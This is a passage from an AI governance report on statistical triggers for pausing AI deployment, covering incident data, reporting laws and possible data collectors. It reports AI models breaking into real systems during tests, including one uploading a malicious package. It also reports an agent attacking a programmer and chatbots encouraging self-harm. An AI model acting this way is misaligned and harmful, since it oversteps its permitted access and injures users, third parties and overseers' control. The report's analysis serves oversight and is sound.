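Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into six phases borrowed from epidemiology, using a fixed rule based on the level and recent trend of incidents. The phases are, in order, no known incidents, rare incidents, rapid expansion, persistent harm without effective controls, persistent harm under control, and harm that good controls keep rare. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance given how often each phase came up.

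Cohen's kappa is a standard way to allow for such lucky matches. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database was almost useless for determining which phase California's collisions were in.

Part of the reason is that the database had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months. California had collisions in every month, so those 46 months could not match. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39. The database also includes incidents in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the official count leaves out. A media-based count with the same scope as the official one might have matched more often.

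Anyone planning a trigger should still worry that press coverage can raise incident counts while collisions fall. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the official records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the level of self-driving incidents in the database rose slightly because the press was covering the story. A regulator relying on the database would have thought the problem was getting worse after Cruise had already taken its cars off the road.

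Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can get more out of the same data. They read the database's reports, leaving out Teslas and small trials in other states, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in risk would come mainly from changes in mileage. This gave them three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival as shown by a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. In a conference abstract, they describe this as recovering boundaries that the statistics miss.

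This is much weaker evidence than the statistical test. The experts were the researchers themselves, who were using the California data in the same study, and they report no blinding and no score. The nearest shifts their software found in California's collisions were in December 2021, six months before Cruise arrived, and August 2023, two months before it left. The assumption about safety also fits poorly with a trigger, which needs to detect when cars become more dangerous per mile.

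### A rise without a spike

Deepfakes have no official record and no measure of exposure comparable to mileage. As a stand-in, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted each tool's stars from users and halved a star's weight every two years. They then measured how far the 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 were above or below their model's predictions.

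The adjusted level shifted upwards in March 2022, well before the raw count surged in 2023. Over the next 43 months it averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean. Abraham and colleagues set the threshold for an outbreak at 2 standard deviations, and no month crossed it. A trigger designed to detect spikes would never have fired, even though recorded incidents rose from about one every four months to 6.5 a month.

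The 43-month plateau is an average, however, and some months were well below it. A separate method of grouping the months put only 30 of the 43 in its high-risk groups. When the software divided the period more finely, the big jump came in January 2023. By February 2025, recorded incidents were at their highest, 13.2 a month, but the tools had become so popular that incidents per unit of exposure were back near the mean.

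The model's predictions also include a time trend that can accelerate, so steady growth in harm raises the predicted counts and makes it harder for any month to stand out. A regulator would need a trigger that responds to a sustained rise as well as a sudden one, although a pause may do little to reduce harm from tools that anyone can download.

### Safer chatbots and more harm in total

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it when people in the United States seek its support about suicide or self-harm.

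| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

On these figures, chatbots became much safer per conversation while the total harm grew by two-thirds. In the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, which looks like a sixfold increase in harm. The entries are also hard to add up. Software estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The range is so wide mostly because two of the entries describe broad patterns instead of single events.

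Nobody has counted the conversations themselves, so the estimates depend on three assumptions:

- ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the proportion of its users who are American give the number of people in the United States who use any chatbot each week. This rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
- Every week, 0.15% of these people have a relevant conversation. This is OpenAI's October 2025 figure for suicidal planning or intent, applied to every month and every company.
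- Chatbots respond badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These figures come from tests of ChatGPT's default models, and again apply to every company.

The change in the harm rate comes entirely from the assumed failure percentages. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful conversations by multiplying relevant conversations by the failure percentage, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones gives the average failure percentage for the year. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60%.

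OpenAI warns that those percentages don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million may be far too high. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A drop from 60% to 8% is a cut of 87%, but other estimates are smaller. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and October model update cut bad responses about self-harm by 65% in real use. On the two self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the same update cut failures by 47% and 44%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers.

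Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. Under the assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). In between, the weekly figure passed 100,000 because use was growing quickly while the failure rate was still 60%. A trigger based on the annual total would have fired in January 2026, after weekly harm had fallen by more than two-thirds from its peak.

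Mengesha and colleagues sort harms into four categories by the direction of the two trends.

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish the direction of both trends, the harm is unclassifiable. Self-harm linked to chatbots is classified as mitigating, which doesn't indicate whether the total is acceptable. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether a trigger should follow the rate or the total.

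To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random combinations from these ranges and classified each one, which gave probabilities of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

The 58.6% figure understates the chance that the harm rate fell. With these inputs, the rate clearly falls in about 82% of the draws, clearly rises in about 14%, and hardly changes in the rest. The method penalises disagreement by subtracting the 14% from the 82%, which leaves about 68% to divide between "mitigating" and "escalating", and the remainder is labelled "unclassifiable". The error factors are also rough guesses, so the decimal places mean very little.

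### When nobody knows the exposure

Exposure is hardest to estimate for fraud and hacking, because attackers don't report their attempts. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, an increase of about half. If exposure means the number of American adults online, which hardly changed, the rate of complaints also rose by about half. If it means the number of attempted scams, which nobody knows, the rate may have fallen. For example, if attempts tripled, the rate fell by about half.

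It also isn't clear how many of the complaints involved AI. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned it, but the FBI's 2024 report had no AI section for comparison. Mengesha and colleagues treated these scams as unclassifiable.

They reached the same conclusion about AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. In data collected by the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, and the size of most firms in the data is unknown, so the fall may not reflect a real decline in breaches at large firms.

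Fraud and hacking are among the harms that an aggregate trigger would most need to cover, but for now a regulator would have only raw totals for them. Banks, phone companies and social media platforms block many attempts before anyone loses money. If they reported how many they block, a regulator would have at least part of the missing denominator, which is the total number of attempts.

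## Who would collect the data

Banks know how many scam payments they block, and AI companies know how many accounts they ban for fraud. A regulator would need both figures and many others to tell whether total harm across AI systems had passed the threshold, but nobody has the job of combining them.

### Who sees what

Suppose a criminal uses an AI assistant to write to the victims of a romance scam. The assistant's developer can read the conversations, if it keeps logs and has a reason to look, but can't tell whether anyone paid. A victim's bank has a record of the payment and the police may have a complaint, but neither has the conversations. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this detection asymmetry. They argue that for most types of AI incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the early signs, and they have the least incentive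 to report them.

A business that builds another company's model into its product sees more of the consequences than the model's developer does, but knows less about the model. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, confidentiality clauses typically stop the business and the developer from seeing each other's data. If the product gives a customer dangerous advice, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the original model, in later training or in the way the business set it up, so each company can plausibly blame another.

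Hospitals and police see injuries and crimes, but they often can't establish what part AI played. When Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, nobody confirmed whether AI had helped the suspects. Developers may see how someone uses their AI without knowing whether harm follows. OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting.

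Security agencies can detect some harms that would not show up even if every AI developer pooled its data. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point to state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence work and investigative journalism uncovered. But the agencies often can't publish what they know without exposing how they learned it.

Unlike most other parties, insurers have verified monetary figures for losses. But they see only insured losses, usually well after the event, and a claim for a fraudulent bank transfer need not mention that the fraud involved a cloned voice. Journalists sometimes get the whole story, because a bereaved family can describe what happened and hand over chat logs. The Future Society's experts thought AI incidents mostly surface through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

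Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported product problems. They told retailers or service providers 81% of the time, manufacturers 26% and government agencies 10%. A government hotline for AI harm would miss most complaints unless companies passed them on.

Collecting reports from scattered sources can work. One study that Wei and Heim discuss estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, through one main system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. But someone has to match up the duplicates, which is much easier for a bird strike with a known time and runway than for a chatbot conversation.

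### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An assistant running on a smaller model may fall under neither.

A serious incident under the Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

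- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists enforcement of the general-purpose rules as starting a year later. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The article requires them "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline.

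The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets more exact reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists them as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the remaining categories. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a clear way to report problems. These duties help developers learn about some of the harm they can't see themselves.

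The EU's reporting rules let a company group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. One developer could therefore file a single report for 30 incidents while another files 30 reports. To tell whether harm had passed the threshold, the regulator would have to count the incidents inside each report.

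Article 73 should produce few or no reports before December 2027, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. That date has not changed, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 available on EUR-Lex, postponed the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the duties that lawmakers had agreed to delay.

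A count of incidents reported under Article 73 of the AI Act would still have a large gap. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. A regulator who wanted to count patients harmed by AI would have to get those figures elsewhere.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers theft of a model's weights (its parameters) or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect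 on 1 January 2027, as amended largely follows California's definitions.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it | Must anyone combine or publish the reports? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
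| EU, Code of Practice | Providers that signed | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities, which must notify the Commission; the AI Office for some systems | No |
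| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Yes, an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, a yearly report |

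The Commission is the closest to a central collector, because reports under both EU articles eventually reach it. It could count the incidents, but it couldn't calculate a rate of harm, because none of these reporting duties requires companies to report total use as well. California's yearly summary comes too late for a trigger that has to work in weeks.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how well reporting rules would pick up real cases. They wrote their own set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then took ten documented incidents through it step by step. The criteria cover these questions:

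1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they belong together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Do countries have to cooperate to contain it?
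7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to international escalation. Severe harm that spreads across borders is also escalated internationally. Lesser warning signs produce an alert, and the rest are discarded.

| Result | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hackers using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a Russian-linked network planting disinformation in AI training data |
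| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | The alleged ricin plot; military targeting software; the school shooter's flagged conversations |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events where AI's role was clear, such as the hacking campaign. The Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified only because the fourth criterion let the researchers assess many small harms together. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but a single image might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-level scale.

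It isn't entirely clear how those two cases passed the severity test, even as groups. Gomez and colleagues report that neither reached level 4 in any category of harm when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the method has no way to combine scores across categories. The researchers must therefore have decided to escalate partly because they judged the harm to be obviously serious.

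From the exercise and from reading the laws, they identified four rule designs that miss harm.

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only after someone is hurt. The developer may notice the theft at once, but any deaths would happen later and elsewhere. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires even a single case of smallpox to be reported.

SB 53 defines catastrophic harm in terms of a single incident. The EU AI Act mentions risks that spread "at scale" but gives no method for finding patterns across incidents.

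A developer would struggle to decide within days whether a chatbot had infringed EU fundamental-rights law. The definition of catastrophic harm in California's SB 53 is easier to apply, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but a breach that harmed 10,000 users could fall well below it. That gap is presumably deliberate, since the drafters were aiming at catastrophes. It still makes SB 53 reports a poor indicator of harm across many systems, because in a normal year there should be almost none.

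Psychological harm from chatbots continuously affects users in many countries. A rule based on cross-border spread would either be triggered permanently or miss it, so Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring for abnormal changes instead.

Anyone can check these criticisms against the laws, so they don't depend much on the ten cases. The evidence that the eight criteria do better is weaker. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. Nobody had independently decided which incidents deserved escalation, so the researchers had nothing to check their results against. The criteria were also designed for calling in international help, for which one grave incident is enough, whereas a trigger based on total harm across many systems needs consistent counts over many months.

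### How banks combine incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to combine related incidents. A firm must report a computer failure or cyberattack once it counts as major, based on measures such as the number of clients affected, duration, cost and the number of EU countries involved. Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and would jointly meet the test. Firms must check for such repeats monthly.

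For example, a faulty software update at a bank with a million clients might cause three short outages of a critical service in four months, each affecting a different 40,000 clients and costing €45,000. DORA's thresholds include 100,000 clients and €100,000, so each outage is well below both. Together the outages affect 120,000 clients and cost €135,000, which passes both thresholds, so the bank has to report them.

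The rule suits AI quite well in one respect, because a developer whose model repeatedly gives the same dangerous advice could combine those cases long before any one of them looked serious. But under DORA each firm looks only at its own incidents. If the same trick defeated the safeguards of twelve companies' assistants and each company logged only three cases, the rule could miss the pattern, whereas a central collector would see all 36 cases.

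To match those cases, the collector would need to know how each safeguard failed. Gomez and colleagues suggest sorting causes into technical flaws, model capabilities and circumstances of use, with a different time window for each. They concede that matching across providers would be hard. Companies tend to treat the necessary details as trade secrets, and a description of a working attack is dangerous if it leaks.

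### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a pattern across companies became visible even though no official body was collecting the data. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

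Meta and Google then confirmed their own cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. By mid-September, the press had reported that models from four leading developers had broken into real systems during tests.

One break-in could be bad luck or one team's mistake, but cases at four companies suggest that the industry's methods for isolating dangerous tests weren't good enough. A regulator could reasonably have asked every developer to check its test environments. A pause in response to this shared weakness would apply to testing, not to products already on sale.

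There is still no reliable total. Anthropic counted incidents and The Indian Express counted companies, so their numbers can't be added together. Nobody has published the number of security tests that ran without a break-in. Developers that reported nothing may have had no break-ins, or may never have searched their logs. A hacked company could find signs of an intruder without learning that the intruder was a model in someone else's test.

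It is unclear whether existing law would have required these disclosures. Anthropic's four cases don't fit SB 53's definitions well, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. A break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies report. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the Act entirely.

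UK government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model, so that case didn't depend on a company coming forward. If outside testers had worked inside every large developer, the pattern might have emerged sooner and with comparable details.

### Four possible collectors

A regulator can get data from unwilling companies. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office order access to certain AI systems, inspect offices and require companies to keep data. Companies that resist can face daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers cover systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI in very large online platforms. But the AI Office may use the data it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the data might not be available for a trigger created by a separate law.

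Compulsory reporting to an authority with legal powers can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average under these laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. After states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

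People are reluctant to confess to an agency that can fine them, and regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make their own work look bad. For these reasons, the FAA has NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its best-known voluntary reporting system. NASA collects the reports and removes the names, and the FAA mostly can't use them for enforcement. The system has received over two million reports since 1975.

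An AI clearing house on this model would suit near misses, but it would be a poor basis for triggering a pause, because the number of voluntary reports depends on how many people choose to report. It might also receive few reports. US railways copied the aviation system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that an AI scheme would do much better, because developers compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run it.

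A clearing house could instead handle compulsory reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each to the right agency. With a similar center for AI, a hospital would not have to work out whether a case belongs with the device regulator, the police or the AI Office.

An independent investigator would be modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which examines crashes but doesn't regulate anyone. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. A similar body for AI could have worked out whether the test break-ins at four developers had a common cause. But NTSB investigations often take a year or more, so such a body might not explain a rise in harm until long after a trigger should have detected it.

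Embedded evaluators get closer to the raw data than any outside body. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This access proved useful in October, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

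These evaluators can publish without the companies' approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and other developers can decline. METR now has people at two rival companies and might notice the same fault at both, but it would need permission to combine what it learned. People working inside a developer also can't see what happens to patients, bank customers and crime victims outside it.

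| Collector | Access | Independence | Confidentiality | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Can compel every provider the law covers | Separate from companies, but may protect its own reputation | Legally protected, though companies fear fines | Days, with short deadlines |
| Clearing house | Broad if reporting is compulsory, patchy if voluntary | High, if it can't punish anyone | Can remove names | Days |
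| Accident investigator | Deep, but one case at a time | High | Shares findings with those involved, then publishes | Often a year or more |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal data, at companies that let them in | Depends on the company's continued consent | Companies can redact | Fast inside the company, slower to publish |

A regulator is the best choice to keep the count because it can require every provider to report, and an aggregate trigger fails if the worst providers can opt out. Embedded evaluators could check that companies report their figures honestly, especially if they had a legal right to be there. Reports of near misses should go to a separate body that can't punish anyone. The regulator would still be short of expertise. The Future Society's experts thought regulators rarely have both the technical skill to interpret what developers disclose and the legal authority to act on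 it.

The regulator would first need to make companies count the same thing. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential" and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, and that the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That category overlaps with the signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI measures, but OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of weekly users and Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations, so the two figures can't be added together.

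## Setting the threshold

Even if every provider counts the same thing, a rise in serious incidents from 20 one month to 31 the next could be due to chance, because counts vary even when the underlying risk stays the same. Analysts can test for this fairly reliably. Whether a real rise is large enough to justify a pause depends on what would be lost by pausing and how much harm the public is willing to bear.

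### Telling a real rise from chance

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit. Take an invented indicator with a baseline of 20 incidents a month and an alarm that sounds at 30 or more. If incidents happen independently, monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Chance alone then produces a false alarm about 2.2% of the time:

P(30 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−20) × 20^i ÷ i! ≈ 0.022, with the sum running from i = 0 to 29

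That is one false alarm every 46 months, which sounds tolerable. But a regulator would watch more than one indicator. Ten independent indicators give 120 chances of a false alarm in a year, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.022)^120 ≈ 0.93

The limit catches most large rises. If the true level doubles to 40, the count reaches 30 or more about 96% of the time. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how often doublings happen. If they occur in one month in fifty, 1,000 months contain 20 doublings, and the limit catches about 19 of them. The other 980 months produce about 21 false alarms, so only about 47% of the alarms are real.

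| Alarm sounds at | False alarms in normal months | Chance of a false alarm within a year, ten indicators | Chance of catching a doubling in its first month | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 15.7% | Almost certain | 99.6% | 11% |
| 30 | 2.2% | 93% | 96% | 47% |
| 35 | 0.15% | 16% | 81% | 92% |

A limit of 35 looks best here, but the table covers only cases where the true level doubles. If it rose by half, to 30 a month, the count would reach 35 only about a fifth of the time.

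Real incidents also come in clusters, because one flaw can cause several at once and one editor can add a batch of old cases. If the variance of the monthly count is twice what the Poisson model assumes, a limit of 30 gives a false alarm in about 8% of normal months instead of 2.2%. *CENTRY* (2026), which presents a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, proves that the long-run share of false alarms will match the calculated probability. The proof assumes a stable baseline, which AI incident data have not had so far.

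A regulator should publish the error rates it expects from whatever limit it picks. The monitoring guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) call for documented tolerances for false positives and false negatives, and a running record of each. False negatives are much harder to record because they produce no alert to investigate.

### Adding up evidence over several months

A fixed limit ignores last month's count. If incidents settle at 28 a month, 40% above the baseline, an alarm at 30 may stay silent for some time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward:

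S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is this month's count and k is a reference level somewhat above the baseline. Any excess over k adds to S and any shortfall reduces it. S can't go below zero, so a long run of low counts can't hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen value.

With k = 25 and a height of 10, four months at 28 give S = 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month. On a single indicator with independent counts, these settings produce a false alarm roughly once in 25 years, compared with once in about four years for the fixed limit of 30. However, they respond more slowly to a sudden jump, because when S starts at 0, the count has to reach 35 to set off the alarm in one month.

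*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a CUSUM for networks of AI agents. Its threshold adjusts automatically to keep the long-run rate of false alarms at a chosen level. This is convenient for engineers but risky for a pause rule, because if harm rises slowly while the threshold is still adjusting, the threshold may rise with it.

Vaccine regulators have a more formal method. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink checks health records every week for side effects of new vaccines. With checks that frequent, a striking result will eventually appear by chance, so its statistical test has to allow for repeated checks.

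Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out the mathematics. Suppose a vaccine's recipients would normally suffer μ heart attacks, and n have occurred. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, the observed count is e^((1−R)μ) × R^n times as likely as it would be at the normal risk. This ratio is largest when R = n/μ. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

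LLR = μ − n + n ln(n/μ)

The LLR is set to zero if n is below μ, because the test is designed to detect only increases. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, statisticians calculate a critical value before monitoring starts, based on how many times they will test the data, how much data they expect and the acceptable chance of a false alarm. They declare a signal the first time the LLR passes that value.

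The same test works on the invented indicator. For monitoring that lasts until 250 expected events, a little over a year at 20 a month, Kulldorff and Silva's tables give a critical value of about 4.11, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5% or less. A fixed limit of 30 has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

At 28 incidents a month, the log-likelihood ratio is 1.42 after one month, 2.84 after two and 4.26 after three. The test therefore signals in the third month, one month before the CUSUM.

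The vaccine test does much worse if the rise comes late. Suppose there are 20 incidents a month for ten months and then the rate doubles. After the eleventh month there are 240 incidents against 220 expected, and the LLR is only 0.88. When the year ends a month later, it is 3.16, still below the critical value. The CUSUM would have raised an alarm in the eleventh month. The vaccine test suits a product whose risk, if any, is present from the first dose. An update can suddenly make an AI assistant more dangerous, so a regulator would have to restart the test at each major update or run a CUSUM alongside it.

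For rare harms, the chance of detecting a rise depends heavily on its size and on the length of monitoring. If monitoring ends at 20 expected events, the test catches a doubling about 92% of the time but a 50% rise only 45% of the time. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring a few events before any signal can improve the test. The standard version may signal after a single early case. Requiring six cases raises the chance of catching a doubling from 92.1% to 94.8%, and the average signal comes slightly sooner, because the critical value can be lower. They suggest a minimum of three to six cases. An AI regulator would have good reason to set a similar minimum, because one widely reported death should prompt an investigation but is weak evidence about the rate of harm.

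### How the vaccine test performed

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, ran the test on records of more than 43 million people. They went back to 2021 and analysed the data month by month, as if monitoring at the time. The test signalled anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, on 30 April 2021 and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 30 September. Both signals came before Korean regulators took safety measures. It gave no signal for heart attacks or for colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition that vaccines aren't thought to cause.

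The results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effects were real when they chose what to test. Their design is at least as useful as the findings for anyone building an AI trigger:

- The bowel condition was a control. If it had risen too, the likely cause would have been a change in how people sought care or how doctors recorded it. An AI regulator could track a type of fraud that AI hardly affects for the same purpose.
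- To allow for late reports, they reduced the expected count instead of inflating the observed one. If 20% of cases normally arrive within a month and 40 are due in total, the test compares the cases received with 8. A single duplicate then stays a single duplicate.
- For each condition they set a minimum increase in risk that had to be exceeded, depending on how severe and how common the condition was. A tiny but certain increase would not produce a signal.

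The baseline remains the weak point. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's developers tested their system, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what they expected from earlier studies. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to a strong trend in recorded seizure rates, most likely because data collection had improved. AI incident reporting is changing at least as fast, so its baselines could mislead in the same way.

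Setting the threshold is also harder because editors withdraw some cases, either as duplicates or because the incident never happened. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* shows that adding missed cases later doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm, but the critical value must allow for events that later drop out. A regulator that had already ordered a pause would also need to decide whether to end it when a case is withdrawn.

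### Finding harm that falls on one group

All these tests need an expected count, which nobody knows for most AI harms. A different approach is to check whether some people file more than their share of the reports. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many reporting systems never deliberately combine their reports and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual cases.

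Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The administrator of a reporting database lists the groups of interest, such as men aged 18 to 29, and finds each group's share of all users. As reports arrive, the test checks whether any group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of users. With β = 2, the test would flag a group that makes up 10% of users only if it accounted for more than 20% of reports, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

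Some groups report harms more readily than others. Suppose no group's ratio of reports to actual harms is more than b times the average. Then a group that passes the test has a true risk of at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. Nobody can learn b from the reports themselves, so this conclusion depends on the assumed value of b.

Testing many groups raises the same problem as tracking ten indicators, because each added test is another chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For ten monthly counts over a year, the correction allows each of the 120 checks a 0.04% chance of a false alarm. The limit would have to rise from 30 to 37, and the regulator would miss about 30% of doublings in their first month. The correction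 weakens their test less, because that test keeps accumulating reports and usually needs only a few more to reach the stricter limit.

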